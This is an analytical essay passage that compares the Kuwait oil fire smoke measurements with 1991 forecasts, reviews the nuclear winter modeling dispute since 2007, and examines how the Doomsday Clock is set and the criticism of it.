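Researchers studied the smoke from two aircraft between May 16 and June 12, 1991. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, by Hobbs and Radke, presented the results in *Science* the following year. The Iraqis had damaged or destroyed 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries and ignited 610 of them. About 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day, even though firefighters had already put out some of the fires. This was more than twice Flak's worst case, so the oil experts had badly understated the size of the fires. The burn rate also more than satisfied Birks's condition.

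The smoke was dense near its source. About 100 km from the fires, the thickest parts let through only about 10% of sunlight and absorbed 75–80%. Bahrain, about 400 km from Kuwait, had its coldest May in 35 years, at 4 °C below normal. Temperatures in Kuwait sometimes fell about 11 °C below normal. Twenty kilometers downwind, the air in the plume contained about 840 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, compared with a US daily average limit of 150 for all particles. MacCracken's comparison with Los Angeles airport was much too mild for places this close to the fires.

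But the aircraft found no smoke above about 6 km, less than halfway to the stratosphere, and most of it was well below that. Hobbs and Radke estimated that the particles stayed in the air for only days and judged the global effects insignificant. Other researchers suggested that traces of the smoke had reached Hawaii and Wyoming, so the forecasts that it would spread widely may have been partly right. But the amounts were too small to affect the climate.

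The outcome also contradicted the warnings about Asian harvests. The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) reported that the Indian monsoon was as strong as ever. Tom Sullivan of Livermore suspected, based on a simulation run afterward, that the smoke had increased rainfall in parts of Asia by seeding clouds. The Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires* reported that specialists who met six months after the fires began found no appreciable warming or cooling of the climate. Small effects would have been hard to identify because Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991 and an El Niño followed.

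Singer's forecast was much closer to the outcome than Sagan's. He greatly underestimated how high the smoke would rise, since much of it reached about 3 km, but he was roughly right about how quickly it would disappear. Sagan had correctly written that the fires would produce too little carbon dioxide to increase the greenhouse effect measurably, though King Hussein of Jordan had warned that they would.

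Sagan later admitted the error in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*. Temperatures had dropped 4–6 °C over the Persian Gulf, he wrote, "but not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared". His 1991 article had not required smoke to reach the stratosphere. In it, he wrote that the smoke would not rise as high as Tambora's particles, or high enough to damage the ozone layer. The forecast still failed, because the smoke stayed too low to travel far and rain removed it too quickly.

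Sagan had told a television audience what the effects "will be", so this failed prediction counts against him more than it would if he had warned of a small probability.

### Why the smoke stayed low

Hot smoke rises while it is warmer than the surrounding air, but a narrow plume mixes with cooler air as it rises and quickly loses its extra warmth. The air over the Gulf also contained stable layers, in which temperature falls little with height or even increases. Smoke entering such a layer is soon no warmer than the air around it, so it stops rising and spreads sideways. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the well fires were not intense enough to push smoke through these layers. *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Browning and colleagues, 1991) had predicted this while the fires were still burning.

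Self-lofting, in which smoke rises because sunlight heats it, could in principle have carried the smoke the rest of the way. Around noon, sunlight was heating the smoke by about 25 °C per day, and observations from the aircraft showed some lofting, but not enough to take the smoke very high. The smoke was paler than expected, partly because the oil burned efficiently. Some wells also expelled salty water along with the oil, which turned their plumes white with salt. By mass, the particles in the combined plume were about 30% salt and 15–20% soot.

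The particles also attracted water, as some of the 1990 evidence on crude oil had suggested they might, so clouds and rain removed them before sunlight had much time to lift them.

The errors in the soot forecast multiplied one another, because the amount of soot in the air is roughly the daily emission multiplied by the number of days the soot stays up. Birks's figures imply about 33,000 tonnes a day and a million tonnes in the air after a month. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes a day. If this soot stayed up for five days, the air held 17,000 tonnes, about one-sixtieth of Birks's figure, although more than twice as much oil was burning as Birks had assumed.

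### Whether the fires refuted nuclear winter

Sagan, Turco and Crutzen had adapted their methods from nuclear winter research, but the failure of their forecast does not necessarily mean that the theory failed too. Hobbs said that some of the numbers behind nuclear winter were "probably a little overblown". His measurements can be used to check how much difference correcting them would make.

The clearest problem was the estimate of how much soot burning oil produces. In their 1990 reassessment, TTAPS assumed that on average 6% of burning petroleum turns into soot, and that petroleum would supply about 34% of the soot in a nuclear war. Hobbs and Radke measured only 0.3–0.6% in the combined smoke from the wells. They thought burning pools of oil were a better comparison for a nuclear war. Two pools in Kuwait gave 1.6% and 2.8%. Replacing the 6% with the pool values, and changing nothing else,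 would reduce the total soot by 18–25%. Even if petroleum produced no soot, about two-thirds of the total would remain.

The paleness of the smoke is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. Kuwait's smoke was pale for oil smoke, but still at least as dark as the smoke in the nuclear winter models. Scientists measure the darkness of smoke by the share of intercepted light that it scatters instead of absorbing, so a lower share means blacker smoke. The share was 0.5–0.6 for the combined Kuwaiti plume, while the 1990 calculations assumed 0.6–0.65 for the mixture of smoke from burning cities.

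The measurements raise more doubt about whether rain would remove soot as slowly as TTAPS now expected. But brine and sulfur from the oil fields probably helped the Kuwaiti smoke attract water, and a burning city would produce a different mixture.

Defenders of the theory can also reply that scattered well fires heat the air very differently from burning cities. According to a US government information sheet published by GulfLINK (1996), nuclear winter requires firestorms and smoke in the stratosphere, and the oil fires were too small to produce widespread cooling. A firestorm is a single mass fire whose central column of rising air draws in wind from every side. Scouras and colleagues note that a plume's height depends on the fire's intensity, and therefore on the available fuel and whether a firestorm develops.

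At 6 gigajoules per barrel, the Kuwaiti fires released heat at roughly 320 gigawatts, or about half a gigawatt for each of some 600 fires. Several studies of city fires assume a burned area of 13 square kilometers because it matches the area burned at Hiroshima. With 15 kg of fuel per square meter, 16 megajoules per kilogram and six hours of burning, such a fire would release about 140 gigawatts into one column. That is nearly 300 times the power of a typical well fire, although all the wells together released more heat.

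Smoke from the wells could therefore stay low while smoke from a city reached the stratosphere. The calculation does not prove that city smoke would rise that high, because it assumes that the fuel is there and burns quickly in one mass. Later fire models differ on these conditions. In 2025, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* still listed fire and emissions among the more uncertain steps between a nuclear war and its consequences.

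The fires weaken one claim from 1990, that a small attack on oil refineries could darken much of the hemisphere. Burning oil produced less soot than TTAPS had assumed, and the smoke attracted water. Fires at refineries and storage tanks could still be more intense than those at isolated wells, so the Kuwait fires do not disprove the claim. They provide even less evidence about how the climate would respond to smoke in the stratosphere, because none of the smoke that the aircraft measured had risen even half that high.

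## The dispute over nuclear winter since 2007

For more than a decade after the Cold War ended, few scientists worked on nuclear winter. When research picked up in 2007, it focused on a much smaller war than TTAPS had studied. Scientists at a US weapons laboratory later disputed the results, and university scientists replied that the laboratory had probably understated the danger.

### The India-Pakistan scenario

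*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, with less than 0.03% of the explosive yield of the world's arsenals, exploding over subtropical cities. In the simulation, land temperatures fell by 1–2 °C for years, and precipitation fell by about 10%. The cooling was much milder than in the TTAPS study, but it lasted longer because the strong subtropical sun heated the smoke, which then rose high into the stratosphere. This process, called self-lofting, had little effect in Kuwait.

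Three later studies used a version of the same scenario, in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton bombs. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) came from universities and a civilian research center. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) came from Los Alamos, which designed the first nuclear bombs. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) came from Lawrence Livermore, which also designs nuclear weapons.

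| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues | Wagman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Estimated from the population density of Indian and Pakistani cities | Based on a suburb of Atlanta | Two of the cases: 10 and 160 kg burned per square meter |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes | Depends on the fuel |
| Height of the soot | Placed at about 9–13.5 km | Simulated; nearly all below 12 km | Simulated; reaches the stratosphere in the 160 kg case |
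| Global cooling | 1.1 °C in the first year, 1.6 °C at its peak | Much smaller | None in the 10 kg case; about 1–1.5 °C for dense cities |
| Duration | More than a decade | Up to 5 years | About 4 years |

Mills and colleagues calculated that a global drop of 1.6 °C, though mild compared with the temperatures in *Parade*, would bring the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years. Frosts would shorten the growing season by up to 40 days in the world's farming regions, and populated areas would lose 20–50% of their ozone.

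Reisner and colleagues wrote that none of their simulations "produced a nuclear winter effect". By a strict definition, the simulations by Mills and colleagues did not either, since they produced only a small fraction of the cooling that TTAPS had predicted. The two groups disagree about whether such a war would damage harvests around the world for years or only slightly affect the global climate.

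### Fuel, firestorms and the height of the soot

Reisner and colleagues used the same climate model as Mills and colleagues, so the model did not cause the disagreement. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills had assumed, they got similar cooling. But when they used the soot from their own fire simulation, most of it stayed low enough for rain to remove it. In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, a side-by-side comparison, the retired meteorologist Hess (2020) reports that most of the soot was below 9 km, where rain removed 78% within two months. The soot cleared about as quickly as 1 million tonnes had in earlier studies.

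Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, who had all worked on the university studies, objected in 2019 that Reisner's team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. A firestorm needs about 40 kg of fuel per square meter, light winds and many simultaneous fires. Robock's group calculated that the Los Alamos simulation had only 1.4 kg per square meter in the 13 square kilometers around the target, and 9.1 kg in the wider area. Toon had estimated 126–945 kg for the 50 leading urban targets in India and Pakistan.

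These assumptions differ widely. The 100 fires would burn 1,300 square kilometers, so producing Mills's 5 million tonnes of soot would take an average of about 3.8 kg of soot per square meter. That is nearly three times the total weight of fuel per square meter that Robock's group found around the target in the simulated Atlanta suburb.

They also objected that Reisner's team had simulated only 40 minutes of burning, whereas the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted for hours. They noted too that the team had assumed dry air. When water vapor condenses in a smoke plume, it releases heat that can push the smoke higher. Scouras and colleagues quote their conclusion that the Los Alamos estimate "may significantly underestimate" the smoke reaching the upper atmosphere.

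In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. The blast would reduce many buildings to rubble, which burns poorly because little oxygen reaches it. In new simulations, soot roughly doubled with 40 kg of fuel per square meter and rose only about sixfold with 720 kg, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They said their original method had probably overestimated soot by a factor of 10 to 100, since it assumed that all the burned fuel turned into soot. But this correction came from burning vegetation, and a city also contains plastics and petroleum, which tend to produce more soot.

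On moisture, the Los Alamos team replied that clouds might remove soot as well as lift it, and agreed that the question needed more research. In later simulations of firestorm plumes, smoke rose much higher in moist air than in dry air, which weakens the team's original result if firestorms form.

The Livermore study roughly reproduced both results by changing the amount of fuel. With 10 kg burned per square meter, the soot soon left the atmosphere and did not affect the global average climate. With 160 kg, it reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. But Wagman and colleagues obtained that cooling by assuming 100 simultaneous fires like the urban firestorms of the past, and they did not show that a modern concrete city would burn that way.

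Both sides sometimes expressed more confidence than their evidence justified. In UCAR's 2014 press release *Regional nuclear war would have global reach*, Mills said the atmospheric effects "for a given amount of weapons deployed" looked even more severe as the picture became more detailed. His team had improved the calculation of what soot does in the atmosphere, but they took the amount of soot the weapons would produce from a 2007 estimate. Their work therefore supported the claim for a given amount of soot, not for a given number of weapons.

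The 2018 Los Alamos paper made the opposite mistake when it called significant global cooling from such a war "highly unlikely". A year later the same group wrote that scientists had to fill critical gaps before making "any meaningful assessment of the probability" of nuclear winter. If the later statement was right, the 2018 paper had understated the risk relative to the evidence. Reisner has since told Eos that the climate effect of a nuclear war is still unresolved.

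Hess recommends assuming the worst case until researchers settle the question, at least "from a disarmament point of view". The cost-loss rule can justify preparing for the worst case, but not presenting it as the expected outcome. Hess also asks both sides to inform the public "without groundless exaggeration".

### What the National Academies concluded

Congress ordered an independent review of the evidence, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee examined every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It found that scientists could simulate the climate's response relatively well but knew much less about how cities would burn, what the fires would emit, and how governments, markets and farmers would react. Past urban fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed. The removal of soot by rain, which Teller had raised in 1984,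 remains "a major unknown".

The committee also criticized the war scenarios that researchers had simulated. Some studies had assumed that countries would use their entire arsenals, but the committee thought they were more likely to use about half. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modeling of its own and did not link any scenario to an outcome. It made many recommendations and did not rank them. One was that US agencies organize projects in which different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do.

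Not estimating the cooling from the 150-warhead war was sensibly cautious. The India-Pakistan studies show that cooling could range from almost nothing to more than a degree, depending on the fuel and the fire. A single figure would have hidden this uncertainty, and a probability would have been largely guesswork.

The National Academies' media advisory for the report is harder to defend, because it gave no estimate of cooling, even a conditional one. Modelers at a civilian center and at both weapons laboratories had found that if about 5 million tonnes of soot rose high enough, the world would cool by roughly 1–2 °C for several years. The advisory could have included that result and explained that nobody knows whether the soot would rise that high. The Academies' 1985 review, written when the models were much cruder, had given a baseline estimate of the smoke and a wide range around it.

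Hansen's idea of reticence requires some sign that scientists privately believed more than they wrote. The committee members went a little further in a public webinar. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they said that only the larger wars would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects, and that the outcome of smaller wars was "context dependent". This is less alarming than the 2014 study, so if the members were holding back some of their views, those views were not necessarily more alarming than what they wrote.

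### Whether findings follow affiliation

Andrew Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that scientists' employers help explain the split. He observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally played them down.

Ross explains the pattern by the consequences of nuclear winter for nuclear strategy. If smoke from a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, an outcome Robock and Toon call "self-assured destruction", a threat to strike first becomes less credible. Ross argues that Los Alamos benefits materially from a first-strike posture and so has an interest in doubting the climate effects. He also complains that scientists at the laboratories do not collaborate with the university researchers,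 and that they question those researchers' objectivity without acknowledging their own institutions' interests.

Ross's main example of the laboratories' attitude is a remark by Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist who co-wrote the 2019 reply. Dubey told the National Academies committee in 2023 that the subject had implications for national security, that other countries were less "science-driven" than the United States, and that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross takes this to mean that scientists should prefer moderate estimates whatever the evidence. Dubey did not say that, but he did bring up military strategy in an answer about how soot falls out of the air.

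The Livermore study is the best test of Ross's argument, but he does not discuss it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US weapons laboratories, paid for the work, yet Wagman and colleagues found that fires in dense cities could cool the whole planet. Michael MacCracken had also taken nuclear winter seriously while working at Livermore in the 1980s. However, the study partly fits Ross's pattern, because the cooling it found was shorter than in the university studies and disappeared when there was little fuel.

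Affiliation affected the Los Alamos study in at least one way. According to Hess, Reisner's team used an Atlanta suburb partly because it had good data on buildings and vegetation, but also because a nuclear weapons laboratory was reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target. The suburb contained much less fuel than the university group expected in South Asian cities. The laboratory's position could therefore have pushed the team toward a reassuring answer even if they didn't want one.

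University scientists have commitments too. Toon received the 2022 Future of Life Award for reducing the risk of nuclear war, and he and Robock have argued publicly that nuclear winter undermines the case for a first strike. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announced a lecture Toon was to give at Stanford that October. It raises the question of "the most probable loss" in a nuclear war, but answers with an extreme outcome that could happen: hundreds of millions of deaths from explosions, and perhaps ten times as many from environmental change and social breakdown, "approaching the population of the planet". The announcement does state that the larger figure is difficult to predict, and it lists the uncertain steps behind it.

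The university results are also less independent than their number suggests. Scouras and colleagues note that some studies don't model the war or the fires and instead take their smoke estimates from earlier papers. Agreement among those studies is good evidence about what soot would do in the stratosphere, but it adds no evidence about whether the soot would get there.

Ross is right that institutions can influence which assumptions researchers find reasonable, but there are too few laboratory studies to establish a general pattern. A study's funding is a reason to check its fuel estimate, but only checking can show whether the estimate is wrong.

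### New work in 2026 and the UN panel

Most of the new modeling concerns what happens after the smoke has risen. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, compared an India-Pakistan war that released 5 million tonnes of soot with a US-Russia war that released 16 million. The smaller war did more damage to the ozone layer because air rises more strongly in the tropics and carried the smoke higher. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports that ultraviolet radiation rose by up to 30% in tropical areas. "Destroy" is too strong a word for that result. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues had also, once again, taken their soot figures from earlier estimates.

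Researchers at the University of Exeter simulated a nuclear war at the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the university's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, Jim Haywood, a co-author of the study, said that it "confirms the global impact of regional nuclear conflicts upon climate". Modelers still disagree about fuel and firestorms, so his statement is more certain than the evidence allows.

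Maariv's *81 שנה אחרי פצצת האטום* ("81 years after the atomic bomb") reported in November 2026 that scientists had used a short entry in the flight log of the plane that bombed Hiroshima to work out how high the smoke cloud rose. Modelers can now compare their simulations with an estimate from a real nuclear firestorm, although Hiroshima was built largely of wood. Progress on the other uncertain steps may be slow. According to the announcement of Toon's lecture, no US federal agency has set up a research program of the kind the National Academies recommended.

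The United Nations is conducting its own review, its first since 1988. The General Assembly created a panel in December 2024 to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, and UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says its 21 experts will report in 2027. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the study, the United States abstained and China voted in favor, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The panel consulted governments and civil society groups in New York in April 2026, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way in November.

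At least one member, Masao Tomonaga, has already announced a conclusion. Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is the panel's co-deputy chair. Around the time of its first meeting in September 2025, he told reporters that the panel hoped to show "through the power of science" that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (*UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, The Nation Thailand, 2025). That overstates the risk relative to the published evidence, since none of the three India-Pakistan studies predicts anything close to extinction. He was expressing a hope and is only one of 21 members, but critics could use his remark to dismiss the report before it appears.

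## The Doomsday Clock

Nuclear winter researchers study what a nuclear war would do to the climate, not how likely one is. The best-known public warning about the likelihood is the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock whose hands stand just before midnight. Midnight originally meant nuclear war, but now it means any global catastrophe that people cause with technology. The clock belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs. In January 2026 the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

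### Who sets the clock, and how

The clock's first setting was a visual choice, not an estimate of risk. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for a magazine cover in 1947 and put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973. He talked with scientists and policy experts around the world and explained his reasoning in the magazine. A Science and Security Board of 18 experts now makes the decision, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. They meet twice a year, consult a Board of Sponsors that includes several Nobel laureates, and announce the result in late January.

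The Bulletin does not publish the exact procedure. Its editor, John Mecklin, declined to describe it for Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, saying only that the setting was the best judgment of top experts and did not come from an equation. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, then chair of the Board of Sponsors, said in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* in 2018 that the board members discuss the threats until they converge on a number, which is "frankly arbitrary". He considered the direction in which the clock moves more important than the time it shows.

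These are some of the main settings:

| Year | Time to midnight | Reasons the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None; the artist chose it by eye |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and the START treaty, which cut nuclear arsenals |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Breakdown in relations among nuclear powers, and inaction on climate change |
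| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive great powers and the collapse of international cooperation |

The group began using seconds in 2020 to address rapid global changes, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026). But Krauss had predicted in 2018 that the steps would get smaller because the "real estate" before midnight was shrinking and people want some of it to be left. If he was right, the size of a move depends partly on how much room remains on the dial.

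### How climate, biology and AI came to count

The board formally began to consider climate change in 2007. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, says the board added emerging technologies and disinformation later. But the editors were already looking beyond nuclear weapons in 1980, when they moved the clock and wrote of a drift toward disaster "in almost all realms of social activity", including crises over resources.

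The board gave many reasons in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate in 2025, and New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, was about to expire. Carbon dioxide had reached a new high while the US government worked against renewable energy. The board also cited "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Scientists from nine countries had warned in December 2024 that such bacteria might escape the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem.

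The board worried that AI could help people design new pathogens and flood public debate with falsehoods, and that armed forces were adopting it despite the dangers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) also cited language models' tendency to make things up. The main statement did not mention people losing control of AI, the danger behind many AI researchers' warnings of extinction.

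The clock was still at 85 seconds to midnight in October 2026. Talker News expects the next announcement in January (*Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?*, 2026).

### The crisis that did not move the clock

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout, the same setting as in 1947, when only one country had the bomb. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020) points out that the crisis began and ended within days, too quickly for the Bulletin to respond. The editors could not have known at the time about some of the worst moments, such as the argument in which the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed starting a war.

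The speed of the Cuban missile crisis does not fully explain why the clock did not move, because Rabinowitch could have moved the hands afterward to record how close the United States and the Soviet Union had come to war. He next moved them in 1963, away from midnight, after the two countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. This makes sense if the clock tracks the general direction of policy, since the crisis had frightened both governments into cooperating. However, the Bulletin has not always ignored near misses. Its account of the 1995 move toward midnight begins with the Russian military mistaking a scientific rocket for a nuclear missile.

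Readers tend to assume that the clock tracks immediate danger. In the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026), a critic familiar with arms control wrongly recalls that the clock came closest to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### What a fivefold change would mean

The clock stood at seven minutes (420 seconds) to midnight in 1947, and the time left has since shrunk by a factor of 4.9. This does not mean that the world is about five times closer to catastrophe, because no quantity has risen fivefold. The Bulletin does not claim that a disaster is five times as likely, would kill five times as many people or will come five times as soon.

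The factor of five also depends on how one reads the clock. The share of the final hour that has passed has risen from 88.3% to 97.6%, an increase of about a tenth. The small recent moves are even harder to interpret. If risk were inversely proportional to the time left, going from 89 to 85 seconds would raise an annual risk of 1% to 1.047%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a global catastrophe that precisely.

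A published probability is easier to examine than a clock setting. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the investment strategist Peter Berezin put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war in the coming year at 10%, as Buiter (2022) reported. The clock then stood at 100 seconds to midnight. If 100 seconds meant an annual risk of 10%, and risk were inversely proportional to the time left, the 1991 setting would mean about 1%, the 1953 setting 8.3% and the 2026 setting 11.8%. The clock stayed at two minutes from 1953 to 1960, and seven years at 8.3% would give a 46% chance of such a war. If 100 seconds meant 1% instead, the chance over those seven years would be under 6%. The clock's history fits both readings, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

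Berezin's 10% is the opinion of one market strategist, but it covers a specific event and period, so if someone repeated it every year, the outcomes could count against it. If the risk really were 10% a year, the chance of twenty years without such a war would be only 12%. No number of peaceful years could show that 85 seconds was the wrong setting for the clock, because the Bulletin has never said how often catastrophe should follow that setting.

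### Critics of the clock

Scientific American's columnist argued that the clock really measures how worried the board members are. He also objected to combining dangers with very different timescales. A nuclear war could devastate the world within hours, while melting the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more even in the worst case, so a "minute" might represent anything from a day to a hundred years. Bronson has conceded that midnight is harder to define for climate change, but she pointed to the climate's tipping points, changes that may be irreversible even though people will not feel their effects until years later.

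Combining the dangers also makes settings from different periods hard to compare. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war was 1% in 1953 and has since fallen to 0.7%, while biology, AI and climate change together now add 0.5%. The total risk would be higher than in 1953 even though nuclear war had become less likely. A newspaper reader who saw that the clock was closer to midnight than at the height of the Cold War would probably conclude that nuclear war had become more likely.

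Another complaint is that the hands now hardly ever move back. By 2022 the Bulletin had moved them forward 16 times and back 8 times, and all three moves since then have been forward. It last moved them back in 2010, citing arms talks between Washington and Moscow and progress at the Copenhagen climate conference. The clock's design allows another move back, and the large one in 1991 shows that the Bulletin can respond to good news. But a board that now moves the hands forward a few seconds at a time would find it awkward to move them back by whole minutes. Moving them back even one minute from the present setting would undo nearly all the movement since January 2017.

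Conservative critics say that the clock reflects the politics of the people who set it. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) calls the clock announcement a political performance serving a progressive agenda. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden* suggested bias in 2022, when the Bulletin didn't move the clock after Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert. That example is weak, since the Bulletin moved the clock to 90 seconds to midnight the following January, while Joe Biden was president. The clock's longer history doesn't suggest simple loyalty to one party either. Its safest setting came under a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, and the Bulletin credited Ronald Reagan's leadership for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

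The critics have a stronger case when they say the board makes political judgments. The 2026 statement urges Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy" and treats the planned American missile defense system as a cause of instability, while supporters see the system as protection. A reader cannot tell how much of a move in the clock reflects physical evidence and how much reflects the board's views on disputed policies.

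Tom Vaughan of Aberystwyth University argued in *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (The Conversation, 2018) that the clock undermines the Bulletin's mission of putting events in context.

Other critics think the clock is too optimistic. Dogra (2026), in *Doomsday Clock Statement Underestimates the Dangers Created in 2025*, argued that moving it by four seconds seriously underestimated the damage to the international order. Julian Cribb, in QOSHE's *Why the Doomsday Clock still underestimates the risk of civilisational collapse* (2026), complained that the board leaves out many of the forces pushing civilization toward collapse. Neither they nor the conservative critics can prove their case from the clock's setting, because nobody has defined a correct one.

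The Bulletin's defenders answer most of these objections by saying the clock is a symbol. Krauss said it was meant to alert people to dangers they don't normally consider, because governments will do nothing if the public is unconcerned. He added that scientists should use emotional tools if they need them. His position is close to one side of Schneider's double ethical bind, but he also said the Bulletin tries to give people more than the number, and each announcement comes with policies that could turn the clock back. Robert Rosner, a former chair of the Science and Security Board, has compared the clock to a canary in a coal mine, which prompts miners to act quickly. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a canary reacts to the gas itself, whereas the clock is set by a committee's judgment.

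The Bulletin also describes the clock in ways that invite a literal reading. In answers to common questions, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) called it a metaphor but also wrote of "its hands showing how close to extinction we are". Mecklin told Scientific American that he understood why people treat the clock as "some kind of metric". They are hard to blame for this, because the Bulletin announces the time to the second.

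### Whether anyone responds to it

The Doomsday Clock could be useful as a call to action even if it measures nothing, but there is little evidence about whether it works. A sound test would give some people the announcement with the clock and others the same facts without it, then compare their opinions or behavior, but the published studies have not done this.

In *A Timely Prophet?*, Vuori (2010) studies the history of the clock's resets. He treats each one as an attempt to persuade the world that something is, or is no longer, an urgent matter of security. He finds that the scientists' arguments appealed to reason while the clock appealed to feeling, and he doubts that an image alone could turn something into a security issue. Vuori interprets what the scientists were trying to do and does not measure how the public reacted.

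Two investment firms have looked for an effect of the clock on share prices. Climateer Investing's *Is proximity to doom good or bad for the stock market?* (2026) reprints the design of a test in which CXO Advisory compared 23 clock settings with the annual returns of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1947 to 2016. Stocks did slightly better when the clock was closer to midnight, but CXO concluded that the clock was irrelevant to returns and warned that the sample was small. Hull Tactical compared the clock's settings and the changes in them with the market's later performance and also found no clear relationship.

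These results are weak evidence about the danger or about public opinion. Berezin advised investors to stay optimistic about stocks despite his 10% estimate, because a nuclear war would destroy the value of every other asset too. So investors could take the clock seriously and still have no reason to sell.

Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Relationship between Doomsday Clock and Patterns of Mortality* describes a comparison, published by the Bulletin itself, of the clock's settings with American death rates. When the clock was closer to midnight, death rates were higher for suicide, Alzheimer's disease, accidents, and alcohol and drug disorders, but lower for cancer, HIV and diabetes. Any two things that change steadily over the same decades will be correlated, and a clock closer to midnight is not a plausible reason for fewer deaths from HIV. The researchers called the study a first step,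 and it provides no evidence that the clock affects anyone's health.

The signs that the annual alarm is wearing off are anecdotal. A writer at Lawyers, Guns & Money called the 2026 announcement a flop that people online either mocked or did not understand, and wanted the Bulletin to drop the clock. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the writer felt no need for the reminder because the news was already bad enough.

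### Whether a symbol can overstate a risk

A setting of 85 seconds to midnight does not correspond to any particular risk, so it cannot overstate the risk relative to the evidence or the outcome. But the board's members would be overstating the danger relative to their own beliefs if they privately thought the world had become safer and moved the hands closer to midnight to get attention. There is no sign that they have done this, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the board's deliberations are private.

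The statements the Bulletin publishes with the clock are easier to judge. In 1949 it wrote cautiously, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near". In 1953 it wrote that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" remained before atomic explosions struck from Moscow to Chicago. That reads as a forecast, and it was wrong if "a few more swings" meant anything less than decades.

In its announcements for 2015 and 2016, the board called the probability of global catastrophe "very high" without giving a number or a time period. Even Berezin's 10% would not be a very high probability in ordinary English, although the same risk repeated every year for several decades would be. Without a time period, readers could not tell whether the board meant the risk in a single year or over decades, and the wording conveyed more certainty than the board had justified.

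When Mecklin defended the clock to Scientific American, he discussed a nuclear winter that might starve nearly everyone and said some studies had suggested that "no more than 50 or 100 bombs would be enough". If he meant enough to cause such a winter, he overstated the published evidence, since the studies of a war with 100 small bombs found cooling of only 1–2 °C.

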